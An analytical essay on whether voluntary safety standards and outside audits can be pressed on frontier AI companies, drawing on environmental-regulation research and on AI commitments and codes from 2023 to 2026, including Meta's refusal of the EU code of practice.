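# Whether voluntary safety standards can be imposed on AI developers who reject external oversight

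## What a voluntary safety standard is, and what developers have been asked to accept

A voluntary safety standard is a set of safety practices that an organisation may decline without breaking the law. Governments have used such standards against pollution since the mid-1980s, and since 2023 they have offered them to frontier AI developers, the companies whose models are at or near the most capable of their time. The developers most often named are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Depending on the standard, developers may agree to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, protect a finished model's files from theft, publish the test results, or let outsiders do some of the testing. OpenAI has accepted nearly all of the standards it was offered, while Meta has accepted some and declined others.

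A voluntary standard is one that a company may decline, so it seems contradictory to speak of imposing one. In August 2025 the European Commission published the first signatories of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, the large models that people can put to many different uses. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic had signed and Meta had declined (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta broke no law by declining, so the code was voluntary in that sense, but signatories could expect less scrutiny from the regulator and smaller fines, which put companies that declined at a disadvantage.

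That suggests a sense of "impose" that makes the question worth asking. Somebody imposes a voluntary standard on a developer by changing the consequences of refusing or accepting it, so that the developer accepts a standard it would rather not have. Whether a standard was imposed therefore depends largely on what the developer would have done if left alone, which is hard to find out. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page promise of internal controls and outside audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, but no court can enforce it. The signatories promised, among other things, to have an internal team check their controls. The law firm Crowell & Moring observed in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive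 Orders* (2026) that many AI developers already have internal safety teams. To the extent that this is true of the six, nobody imposed that part of the accord on them.

### The four decisions

A company makes four decisions about a voluntary safety standard. It can say yes to some and no to others, and it can make them years apart. News reports usually cover only the signing.

A company first decides whether to accept the standard, a step called participation. A company that has publicly accepted is a signatory, and one that was invited but declined is a holdout. How much a signature covers depends on the wording. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023. The commitments that seven companies signed in July covered models more powerful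 than any the industry had then released. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company some way behind the leaders could have signed the July version without taking on obligations for any model it was likely to build soon.

Wang and colleagues list several ways a signatory can fail to comply with a standard. It can claim to take part and ignore the recommendations, carry out only some of them, or carry them out in a way that nobody outside the company can verify. Accepting a standard in public while changing nothing in practice is called symbolic adoption, and vague wording makes it easy. For example, the 2023 signatories committed themselves "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but it is unclear what would count as failing to empower one. Wang and colleagues had to turn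 the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score any company.

A company also decides whether to allow outside examination, which is inspection, testing or audit by people it does not employ or direct. They may examine a model or the company's own conduct. In 2023 the companies promised external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find out how it fails, but nobody arranged for outsiders to monitor whether the companies were keeping their promises. A developer might be comfortable with testers who probe its model and much less comfortable with auditors who read its internal records. It worries about its exposure, the harm it expects from what examiners may find, leak or pass to courts, regulators and rivals.

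Keeping a standard secret lowers exposure, but the public then learns less. In the summer of 2026, the White House developed a framework for vetting frontier models before release and discussed it with selected companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that it had no plans to publish the framework, and *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the text was still unpublished in September. A company can accept a standard like that and comply fully without anyone outside the arrangement being able to tell.

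The last decision is to stay when staying becomes burdensome. Most of the burden of a safety standard comes after signing, when a test result delays a launch or a rival ships first. The 2023 signatories said they intended to keep their commitments until regulation on the same matters came into force, but gave no date. President Trump later rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the companies' commitments, which outlasted the administration that had obtained them. Staying also has an autonomy cost, which is the value an organisation places on setting its own rules and loses when it accepts someone else's, even in a year when nothing goes wrong.

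Microsoft's chief executive went to the White House lunch in September 2026 but did not sign the accord. By then, Microsoft had already agreed to give the US government access to its models under a Commerce Department testing programme, as Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported. Counting signatures would therefore place Microsoft among the companies that stayed out, even though it had agreed to let government testers in.

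There is a simple way to see why a signature alone tells us little. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, a review of voluntary environmental programmes, treat the effect of a programme as a function of two factors, the number of firms that take part and the average effect on each. If *N* firms join and each changes its conduct by *a* on average, the total is roughly *N* × *a*. A programme with a thousand signatories and no change in conduct achieves nothing, and the same goes for a strict programme that nobody joins. (Firms outside a programme may pick up its habits as well, but Coglianese and Nash judge that effect weak at best.)

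The formula needs some care when applied to AI. Pollution adds up, so a hundred clean factories can make up for a few dirty ones. But if the worry about AI is a single very bad accident, five careful companies do not make up for a careless sixth. In that case, and with so few frontier developers, which company refuses to sign may matter more than how many have signed.

### Who writes the standard

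Coglianese and Nash sort voluntary programmes into three types, a classification they credit to Segerson and Li (2000).

In a public voluntary programme, a government sets the requirements and invites firms to join. One example is the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme, which encouraged companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995, and publicly recognised those that committed themselves. The EU AI Pact of 2024 is similar. The European Commission invited companies to sign pledges that anticipated parts of the EU's AI Act before the Act's duties applied to them.

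Governments and firms can also negotiate an agreement that sets the terms. The White House commitments of 2023 are one example. Another is the Paris Call, which the French president's office published on 9 November 2026 as *Paris Call for AI safety and security*. Governments and companies signed the same text, and the companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

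In the remaining type, the unilateral standard, firms or their trade associations write the requirements without direct input from government. In AI this is usually a frontier safety policy, a developer's own published rules on which model capabilities require which precautions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is an early example.

Some standards do not fit neatly into one category. The White House accord looks like a negotiated agreement because a president signed it. But *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) compiles press accounts that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord and circulated the draft before the lunch. Two people told Politico that Nvidia's chief executive and administration officials helped shape the text. If these accounts are right, the accord began as an industry standard that a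 government adopted, and it would be odd to treat Meta as a reluctant company that was persuaded to sign, since it had a chance to leave out any terms it could not accept.

The standards can also be ranked by how much control a developer gives up. A developer that has only a frontier safety policy writes the rules, judges whether it has met them and can rewrite them whenever it likes. If it signs a joint text such as the accord, it can no longer change the wording alone, though it still chooses and hires its auditor. A developer that takes up the offer in President Trump's order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives its model to federal agencies before wider release. It is free to decline, since the president stated in the order that nothing in that part authorises a mandatory licence. The EU code is closer to law, because signing it is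 one way to show compliance with duties that also bind developers that don't sign. Audits required by law are at the far end of the scale, because a developer cannot refuse them. Illinois has enacted such a requirement, as Crowell & Moring notes.

The scale is rough, because who wrote a standard is an uncertain guide to how much examination it involves. The 2023 commitments came out of talks with a government and the accord apparently came from Meta, but the accord is the one in which companies promised an outside audit of their own controls.

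### The instruments, 2023 to 2026

| Instrument | Who asked | Who accepted | Who declined or stayed out | Outside examination | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Biden administration | 16 companies in three rounds, by the count of Wang and colleagues, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and, a year late, Apple | No known refusal; xAI is not on the list | Yes, of models; none of the companies' conduct | None |
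| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments | 16 companies at first, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | No known refusal | Where the company thinks it appropriate | None |
| EU AI Pact, September 2024 | European Commission | More than 100 companies, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Apple and Meta, at the launch | No | None |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, August 2025 | European Commission | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, among others; xAI for the safety and security chapter only | Meta | Yes, for the riskiest models, with exceptions | None for declining; the AI Act has fines of its own |
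| US pre-release access order, June 2026 | White House | No public list; Insurance Journal names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI in an earlier testing programme | Not public | Yes, of models, by federal agencies | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | White House, on a draft by Meta's chief executive | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Amazon and Microsoft attended and did not sign | Yes, of the company's controls, by an auditor it hires | None |
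| Paris Call, November 2026 | French government | Ten companies by BetaKit's count, among them Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI | Google and Meta had not signed at the launch | Some independent testing of models | None |

The fourth column needs the most caution, because few of the companies in it are known to have refused. Meta publicly refused the EU code, but press accounts of the White House lunch do not report that Amazon or Microsoft was asked to sign and declined. A "yes" under outside examination can mean anything from federal staff testing a model to an auditor the company pays, who counts as an outsider only if the company does not direct the work. The last column hardly varies, so sanctions written into the texts do not explain why some companies signed and others did not, except perhaps in the EU, where a law with fines backs the code. The rows also do not divide developers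 neatly into the willing and the unwilling. Meta declined the code but drafted the accord; Google signed both but was missing from the Paris Call at its launch; Microsoft did not sign the accord but endorsed the Paris Call, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. The accord had gained no visible signatories by 3 December 2026, when officials met the same six companies, with SpaceX in xAI's place, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported.

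### Four views of what brings a developer in

One view is that rewards can persuade developers who reject oversight to accept a standard. The rewards could be money, public recognition, lighter regulation or a safe harbour, which is legal protection for those who meet a stated standard. Another view is that developers will bind themselves and police each other. Zuckerberg suggested something similar when he described the accord as something "that the whole industry could come to". Coglianese and Nash's review lends support to a third view, that companies volunteer mainly under the threat of law, meaning how likely they think it is that refusal or failure will bring binding rules. The most sceptical view is that only a legal duty reaches a developer that does not want oversight. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, came close to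 this view when he told Global News that without regulators to follow up on the Paris Call "it will never work".

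## Why organisations refuse outside examination even when it is paid for or rewarded

Payment can overcome some of a developer's reasons for refusing outside examination much better than others. The best evidence comes from pollution control, where Coglianese and Nash found that most voluntary programmes attracted only a small percentage of eligible firms, despite offering recognition, advice or lighter inspection. Some of the firms that stayed out probably gave the matter little thought. Others worried about what an examiner might find or do, and the rewards did nothing to address those worries.

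### What a company weighs

Suppose that a company accepts outside examination when

*R* + *L* > *C* + *E* + *A*

On the left, *R* is the reward for accepting and *L* is the expected loss from refusing, such as lost customers or a stricter law. On the right, *C* is the cost of compliance, *E* is exposure and *A* is the loss of autonomy. The inequality was made up here to separate the reasons for refusal and is not an established model. Managers would struggle to put a figure on *E* or *A*, and most would never try. But they still have to decide whether to accept, and the inequality helps explain why a generous offer can fail.

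Suppose a regulator offers a chemical company $200,000 a year to let outside auditors inspect its plants. Each year, the audits would cost the company $300,000 in fees, staff time and minor repairs, while refusing them would cost it about $100,000 in business from customers who care about outside audits. Either choice would leave the company about $100,000 a year worse off, so an official who knew only these figures would expect it to accept a slightly larger subsidy.

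The company's lawyers, however, think there is one chance in ten that the auditors will find old contamination under one of the plants. If they do, there is an even chance that the finding will reach a court and cost the company $20 million. Exposure is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 × $20 million, or $1 million. The directors also value running the plants their own way at $400,000 a year. The right side of the inequality is now $1.7 million and the left side is $300,000. Doubling the subsidy raises the left side to $500,000, so the company still refuses. To persuade the company with money alone, the regulator would have to offer more than $1.6 million, eight times its original offer.

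The table shows what other changes to the offer would do, in thousands of dollars.

| Offer | *R* | *L* | *C* | *E* | *A* | Left side minus right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original subsidy | 200 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 400 | −1,400 |
| Subsidy doubled | 400 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 400 | −1,200 |
| Subsidy doubled, and findings very unlikely to reach a court | 400 | 100 | 300 | 50 | 400 | −250 |
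| The same, and the company chooses its auditor | 400 | 100 | 300 | 50 | 100 | +50 |

The company accepts only the last offer. By then it has agreed to much less than the regulator first asked for, because it picks the auditor and the auditor's findings will rarely hurt it. A regulator can often get a signature this way, but the public may learn less from the examination as a result. (It may also learn more. Staff who know that their answers will stay out of court might speak more freely to an auditor.)

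Doubling the subsidy, which was useless on its own, can make a difference if the company already expects a law. Suppose the company believes that if it refuses, there is a probability *q* that the legislature will impose the same audits without a subsidy. Refusing then costs it *q* × $1.7 million on top of the lost business. The company accepts the original subsidy if *q* is above about 82 per cent, and the doubled subsidy if *q* is above about 71 per cent. This calculation assumes that accepting prevents the law. One company among hundreds cannot count on that, though one of five or six frontier AI developers might have more reason to believe it.

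*R* counts only what a company gains by joining and would not get by staying out. In a review of voluntary environmental measures, *Factors in Firms and Industries Affecting the Outcomes of Voluntary Measures*, Prakash points out that a programme's good reputation often spills over to firms that never joined. If half of an industry accepts audits and the public comes to think better of the whole industry, the other half gets much of the benefit without being audited. Prakash's remedy is a logo or certificate that lets outsiders tell members from non-members. He also describes an exception in which the largest American chemical firms designed and promoted their industry's Responsible Care programme themselves, and tolerated free riders because they expected to get most of the goodwill anyway.

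### Legal exposure

American companies' response to ISO 14001 is probably the clearest documented case of firms passing up recognition because of what examiners might find. ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to identify the harm its operations do, set goals for reducing it and check its progress. The non-governmental International Organization for Standardization sponsors it. To be certified, a company must pay an outside auditor to verify its system. It can then show customers, regulators and critics that someone other than its own staff has checked the system.

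By March 2001, according to figures Prakash collected, 6,261 facilities in Japan had the certificate, 2,400 in Germany and 2,010 in Britain. The United States had 1,420, slightly fewer than Spain. The gap is much wider when adjusted for the size of the American economy.

Prakash attributes the gap to the audits' legal status. American firms wanted the audits covered by attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications between a lawyer and a client out of court, in case the auditors found something incriminating. Many environmental groups opposed this because they thought firms would abuse it. The US Environmental Protection Agency did not grant the privilege, and American firms remained unenthusiastic.

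This fits the inequality well. The audit fee can hardly have been the main obstacle, since Japanese and German firms had to pay for certification too. But Prakash compares countries that differ in many ways besides their rules on privilege. A Japanese exporter may have wanted the certificate for its European customers, for example, while an American firm selling mostly at home had less use for it. The figures also count only certificates, so they don't show how many American managers considered ISO 14001 and turned it down for legal reasons.

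The environmental groups also had a serious point. With privilege, a company could pay to find out about contamination under its plant and then keep the report to itself. Privilege might have brought American firms in, but it would have removed part of what outsiders wanted from the audits. Some firms had to join without it. Prakash mentions that Ford required its suppliers to get the certificate. This left the suppliers' exposure unchanged, but refusing could lose them a major customer.

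Under Mexico's Clean Industry Program, as Coglianese and Nash describe it, a firm hired outside auditors to find out where it was breaking environmental rules, then agreed a plan with the government to fix the violations. Once it had completed the plan, it received a certificate and two years free of inspections. The programme tended to attract larger and dirtier plants, which regulators had fined before they joined, even though it began with an audit for violations.

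One explanation is that these plants had less to lose from being examined, since the government already knew about at least some of their violations. They also had more to lose by refusing, because another inspection could mean another fine. The reward protected them from that risk, which cash would not have done. But the plants that joined were also more likely to sell abroad or to government suppliers, and those buyers may have mattered as much as the amnesty. After the two years ended, members and non-members were equally likely to be fined. Coglianese and Nash note that this could still count as a success if the members would otherwise have broken the rules more often.

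Some organisations refuse for reasons other than fear of being examined. When the Environmental Protection Agency launched its 33/50 programme in 1991, it contacted nearly 10,000 facilities, and 1,300 of them, or 13 per cent, agreed to take part. The law already required the facilities to file annual public reports on the toxic releases that the programme wanted them to cut, so joining would have exposed very little new information. Some of those that did not join may have found the cuts too expensive. Others may have left the agency's letter unanswered because they had nobody to deal with it. *Calling all volunteers* (2020), a survey of research on environmental self-regulation, lists dedicated managers among the factors that lead firms to join. A lack of staff is unlikely to explain refusals by frontier AI developers, which are large, closely watched and in regular contact with governments.

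### Secrecy and distrust of the examiner

A company with a spotless legal record can still have secrets to keep from rivals, such as a manufacturing process, a product plan or a list of customers. Attorney-client privilege would be little help in protecting them. The risk depends on who the examiners are, whom else they work for and what they take away with them.

Prakash ranks four kinds of audit by their credibility with outsiders. From least to most credible, they are audits by a company's own staff, by managers from its industry association, by external auditors the company pays, and by external auditors someone else pays. The company's control over the auditor mostly declines in the same order, so it usually has the most reason to resist the audits that outsiders find most credible. It can fire its own staff, and it can choose an auditor it pays and write confidentiality into the contract,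 but it has little hold over an auditor paid by someone else.

An auditor from the industry association may well work for a competitor and would recognise which details were valuable. A company worried about trade secrets might therefore prefer a government inspector, while one worried about lawsuits might prefer the industry auditor. The same company could consistently accept one kind of outside examination and refuse the other.

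A company has more to fear from any given secret when it distrusts the auditor. In the invented example, the lawyers thought there was an even chance that a finding would end up in court. If they came to believe that the auditor was certain to pass it on, the company's exposure would double to $2 million, even though nothing at the plants had changed. A promise of confidentiality reduces that exposure only as far as the company trusts the people making it, and their successors, to keep it.

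American companies had reasons to be wary of cooperating with the Environmental Protection Agency. Prakash cites a figure that litigants challenged 70 per cent of the agency's conventional regulatory decisions in court. Voluntary programmes were partly meant to improve relations between companies and the agency, but a company that expects to meet the agency in court may be slow to show it anything beyond what the law requires. Environmental groups also suspected voluntary codes of keeping companies out of public view, and their opposition reduced the goodwill a company could expect to earn by joining.

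### Small duties that grow

Companies also have to consider that a standard may become more expensive when its sponsor revises it. If a duty costs $300,000 a year now and managers think there is an even chance that the cost will triple at the next revision, they should budget for $600,000 a year from then on. A company that leaves a safety programme attracts more attention than one that never joined, so a cautious manager may turn down a duty the company can afford now rather than risk having to leave later.

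Sponsors do raise their requirements. Coglianese and Nash cite a 1996 review that attributed high participation in the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme to how easily firms could join. Participation was 13 per cent, which Prakash considers low and which was high only compared with other voluntary programmes. The agency tried to continue the programme with additional entry criteria but did not succeed.

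Vague requirements create a similar worry, because a company cannot tell in advance what officials will ask of it. Under another American scheme, Project XL, the agency offered individual firms exemptions from regulations if they could show "superior environmental performance" by other means. The exemptions were valuable, but the agency never made clear what counted as superior. Negotiating an agreement took more than 20 months on average, and businesses complained about the wait. Environmental organisations feared that the exemptions would let companies off too lightly. Under pressure from both sides, the agency stopped accepting proposals in 2003.

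Coglianese and Nash describe a wider pattern that researchers call the participation paradox. The programmes with the greatest benefits tend to attract the fewest members, because governments attach demanding entry requirements to them. In the inequality, *R* and *C* rise together. An official who makes an offer more generous usually has to ask for more in return, if only to justify the generosity to critics, so the offer may be no more attractive than before.

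A voluntary duty can also turn into a legal one. Prakash notes that technologically advanced firms may gain when this happens, because stricter rules make it more expensive for rivals to enter the market. A company that lags behind the leaders might therefore refuse a standard it could afford, for fear of helping to turn their practice into law. It is doubtful that refusing would protect the company, since the leaders can volunteer without it. Prakash also observes that firms write voluntary policies to pre-empt or shape regulation, and a company that stays out gives up some of that influence. Fear of growing duties can therefore be a reason to refuse a standard or to help write it, and the company's choice probably depends on how much say it expects to have.

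### Independence and the attitudes of managers

A large enough reward could in principle outweigh each of the drawbacks described so far, but not when an organisation exists to be independent of the body offering the reward. For example, a newspaper whose readers buy it because it takes nothing from the government would lose readers if it accepted a government grant, even one with trivial conditions. It would probably lose more readers if the grant were larger.

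The inequality covers this case if autonomy cost depends on the reward. Let *A* = *a* + *bR*, where *a* is the part that does not depend on the reward and *b* is the independence lost, in dollars, for each dollar received. The organisation then accepts when (1 − *b*)*R* + *L* > *C* + *E* + *a*. If *b* is 0.5, lost independence cancels half of every subsidy. If *b* is 1, no subsidy makes any difference, and if *b* is above 1, a bigger offer makes refusal more certain. The sponsor would then do better to offer less money, or to route it through someone the organisation does not mind being associated with.

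Few companies are in the newspaper's position, but a milder version of the same thing appeared in interviews about Performance Track. In that programme, the Environmental Protection Agency recognised industrial facilities that committed to do more than the law required. Researchers paired five facilities that had joined with five that had not, matching them by industrial process, size and type of community. All ten also had clean compliance records, so differences in public record or line of business could not easily explain why one facility in each pair joined and the other did not.

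Coglianese and Nash report that the differences in this comparison were internal. Participants had more support from management for joining, saw environmental excellence as a larger part of their identity, and placed more value on being seen by outsiders to do well. In some organisations, such programmes reinforced managers' existing view of themselves as leaders, while managers in others saw "paperwork" that amounted to little more than "fluff".

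Facilities with records as good as the participants' still stayed out, which counts against the common suspicion that an organisation that refuses examination must have something to hide. A public record shows only what regulators have found, so it cannot rule out hidden problems. But the interviews suggest that a manager may care about pollution as much as a colleague elsewhere does and simply have no interest in a plaque for it. Public recognition is worth almost nothing to that manager, so *R* is close to zero, and a government that offers more recognition barely raises it.

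If every company with nothing to hide accepted outside examination, customers and regulators would treat a refusal as strong evidence that a company was hiding something, and pressure to accept would grow until almost every company did. That pressure doesn't build if enough companies refuse for innocent reasons, because companies with something to hide can then claim the same reasons, and outsiders cannot tell them apart.

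Ten facilities in one region are a small sample, and managers explaining a past decision may give the reason that sounds best. Even so, the matching removed at least the visible part of the differences in size, pollution and regulatory history between firms that join voluntary programmes and firms that do not. Those differences are a problem for much of the research on such programmes.

### Whether control itself provokes resistance

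People who would have done good work when trusted may do worse work when somebody checks on them, a further harm that the terms in the inequality don't fully capture. Kosfeld and Falk (2006) tested this in a laboratory in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. One participant, the principal, benefited from the work of another, the agent. Before the agent decided how much to do, the principal could impose a minimum or leave the agent free.

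Most agents in the experiment did less when the principal controlled them by setting a minimum. If agents were purely selfish, a minimum could only have helped the principal, because an agent left free would do as little as possible. When Kosfeld and Falk asked the agents how they felt about being controlled, most of those who had reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

Kosfeld and Falk, however, describe the effect on the principal's earnings as nonmonotonic, which means that it changed direction as control varied. In an invented example, seven out of ten agents each do 20 units of work if left free and the other three do none, which makes 140 units in total. If the principal imposes a minimum of 5, the willing agents take offence and drop to 10, the selfish ones rise to 5, and the total falls to 85. If the minimum is 18 instead, all ten must do at least that much,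 and the total is at least 180. Weak control is the worst choice here, because the principal loses the agents' goodwill and gets little extra work in return.

Outside the laboratory, the results are mixed. *Is There a 'Hidden Cost of Control' in Naturally-Occurring Markets?* used data from nearly 3,000 households and found little support for harmful effects of control in real labour markets. Workers did respond to good treatment with effort, as the laboratory results suggest, but they worked harder when their rewards depended on what they did than when the rewards were unconditional.

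Another field experiment, with 693 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job market, did find that control reduced performance. The workers earned a flat dollar for extracting information from 20 photographs of lacrosse matches, some much harder to read than others. All of them did one round without any control. In the next round, some learned that they would lose their pay if they declared more than eight photographs unreadable. This group's average performance was 5.5 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Workers who had put more time into the first round did 8.7 per cent worse, while those who had put in less time did not get worse. Performance fell by about a fifth on the hardest third of the photographs and did not change significantly on the easiest third.

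The two field results conflict less than they seem to. The researchers on Mechanical Turk deliberately chose a control that was easy to get round, since a lazy worker could call a photograph readable and type in nonsense. It could offend willing workers but could hardly discipline lazy ones. The household experiment tied rewards to what workers did, which gave lazy workers a reason to try harder. Both results are compatible with the laboratory finding that the effect of control depends on how much it actually compels people to do.

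It is much less clear that any of this carries over to companies. The participants in these experiments were individuals, and somebody else decided whether to control them, whereas a company invited to join a voluntary standard makes that decision itself. The experiments are therefore more relevant to how people behave after a company has signed than to whether it signs. Directors and lawyers are also involved in a company's decision. A chief executive insulted by an audit request would still have to explain to the board why the company was turning down a profitable offer. That should weaken the effect of hurt feelings, though less so in a company where one person can overrule everybody else.

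Resentment could do more damage lower in the organisation, among the people whose work the auditors inspect. They could do only what the auditor checks and neglect the rest. An AI engineer who resents the auditor can still run a required safety test, but she might put less effort into searching for failures that nobody has thought of yet. That search is harder to do and harder for an outsider to verify, so a drop in effort might go unnoticed for a long time. The losses on the harder photographs make this a reasonable worry, though working with lacrosse pictures is very different from working in an AI laboratory.

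The Performance Track interviews are closer to the decisions companies make, but they do not show that managers felt distrusted. A manager who calls a programme "fluff" is complaining that it is pointless. A more demanding programme with a better reward might change her mind, but a manager who takes the request for an audit as an accusation would probably like that programme even less.

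## The case made by AI developers who refuse

AI developers who turn down a voluntary standard usually object to its text rather than to being examined. On 18 July 2025 Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, he said the code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. He said this "over-reach" would slow the development of advanced models in Europe.

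This argument is stronger than it may look. The AI Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the code. Suppose the Act requires a developer to test its model adequately, and the code adds that an outsider must run the test. A court might decide that a good internal test is adequate, but a developer that had signed the code would find that hard to argue because it had promised an outside test. It would have given up part of its legal defence in return for an easier relationship with the regulator. The extra duty also comes from independent experts rather than the legislators who passed the Act. A company could think this a bad bargain and still intend to obey the law in full.

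Declining the code also carries legal uncertainty, which weakens the case for refusing. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that does not sign must show that it complies by other means, so Meta exchanged one legal risk for another. Refusing makes sense if its lawyers were confident in their own way of complying or thought a signature would be hard to take back.

### What the refusers said, and what they accepted later

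Meta had already declined to join the EU AI Pact in September 2024, as had Apple and Elon Musk's social network X, but the reasons were much milder then. Meta said it was concentrating on complying with the AI Act and might join the pact later (*Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact*, The Independent). Apple said it was working directly with the EU authorities (*Apple, Meta refuse to join EU's AI Pact*, Neowin). In *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission’s AI Pact*, Bustamante (2024) described all three as sceptical of the EU's new AI laws but quoted no explanation from X.

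Staying out of the Pact was a poor predictor of what a company would do next. The French developer Mistral was also absent from the signatories, according to Agence Europe's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories*, but it later signed the code that Meta refused.

xAI, Musk's AI company, took a middle course on the code. It signed the chapter on safety and security and left out the chapters on transparency and copyright. It said that parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

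Meta could have done the same. When it announced its decision, the Commission had already made clear that companies could opt out of individual chapters, as MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) pointed out. So a dislike of the copyright rules cannot fully explain Meta's refusal. Either Meta also objected to something in the safety chapter, or it did not want to be a signatory at all.

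A year later Meta did sign a different Commission-backed code, which covers how companies mark and label content made by AI. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presented the signature as a continuation of labelling work that Meta had begun in February 2024. The timing suggests another motive. Meta published the statement on 28 July, five days before the labelling duties became law, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) called the reversal "narrower than it looks", since a company can consistently reject rules about its models and accept rules about labels. Even so, the signature makes it hard to argue that Meta rejects everything the Commission endorses.

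Meta was still not a signatory of the general-purpose code in September 2026, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It did appear on the list of labelling signatories that the European Commission (2026) published that summer and kept updating, but xAI and Apple did not. Meta and xAI had thus made opposite choices about which commitments to accept. Meta has also kept the regulator informed without signing the general-purpose code. At the end of November, the Commission confirmed that Meta had told it about the upcoming European release of its Muse agent, according to the Cyprus News Agency's Κωστάκη (2026) in *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*.

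### Telling a real obstacle from a pretext

A company's stated reason for refusing oversight may be sincere, or it may hide one that would sound worse. Outsiders can watch what happens when somebody removes the obstacle the company cites. If the reason was sincere, the company should become more willing to accept oversight.

A developer with a genuine legal objection to the code should be able to name the clause and say what wording it would sign. xAI came close to doing this when it singled out the copyright provisions and signed the chapter that did not contain them. Kaplan's complaint, at least as the press quoted it, was too general to fix. Meta's position would look much stronger if a regulator used the code to penalise a signatory for something the Act permits, and weaker if the Commission redrafted the disputed measures and Meta then found new uncertainties in them.

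**Trade secrets.** Google raised concerns that the EU rules could expose trade secrets, slow approvals and demand more than existing copyright law does, but it signed the code anyway. A smaller developer whose business depends on one training method might have more to lose. One way to test whether secrecy is a developer's real concern is to offer an examination on its own premises, with no files taken away. A developer that accepts shows that it was worried about leaks. One that refuses probably has another reason, unless it thinks that what the examiners remember could help a rival.

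A review before release can shrink a developer's lead over a rival that skips it. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reports that during talks on a US order in the spring of 2026, one draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release, while some companies wanted about 14. If a developer is 90 days ahead of its nearest rival and only the developer is reviewed, a 90-day wait uses up the whole lead, while a 14-day wait uses up less than a sixth of it. If both submit to the same review, neither gains on the other.

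The delay may also be shorter than the review. If the government reviews a model while the developer runs the final tests it would have run anyway, the launch slips only by the number of days the review outlasts those tests. A developer that tests for 60 days would lose 30 days to a 90-day review and none to a 14-day one. So a developer that says a review will make it lose the race should be asked how long its own tests take. If it tests for only a few days, the launch would slip by most of the review's length, but such short testing is also a good argument for the review.

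A company's willingness to bargain over the number of days suggests that delay would really harm it, since a company that only wanted an excuse could have refused outright. But a company might also push for a period too short for examiners to find anything. Whether 14 days is enough depends on the tests, and examiners can judge that better than a developer waiting to launch.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that others can run and alter the model on their own machines. When Meta declined the AI Pact, Bloomberg's *Meta to Spurn EU's Voluntary AI Safety Pledge Ahead of New Law* (2024) pointed out that its open Llama model set it apart from the other large technology companies. Meta's spokesperson did not give this as the reason, but it would have been a fair reason to refuse certain duties. A developer cannot monitor how strangers use a copy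 on their own computers, or withdraw the copy if a fault is found.

This objection applies only to duties that begin after release. Testing before release is, if anything, more important for an open model, because the developer cannot recall the weights once they are published. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models and signed the code, so open release does not make signing impossible. A company that raises this objection should be willing to sign for any models it keeps on its own servers.

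**Distrust of whoever sets or applies the standard.** The draft US order would have given the Treasury a leading part in finding and fixing security flaws in AI models. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) reported that a technology industry source asked what expertise the Treasury had, since two other federal bodies normally do such work. Officials also disagreed about who should test models. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) described a dispute in which the Commerce Department wanted to keep control of testing and the intelligence agencies wanted a share. Commerce's testers did not necessarily have access to classified information that might help them judge the risks.

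A developer can reasonably doubt that an examiner is competent or politically neutral, and it can address that doubt by naming an examiner it would accept. Agreeing to the same test from another agency would show that the doubt was real, while rejecting every candidate as incompetent or political would show that the developer objects to the test itself. A company that dislikes the European Commission's politics but gives American testers access to its models is therefore behaving consistently.

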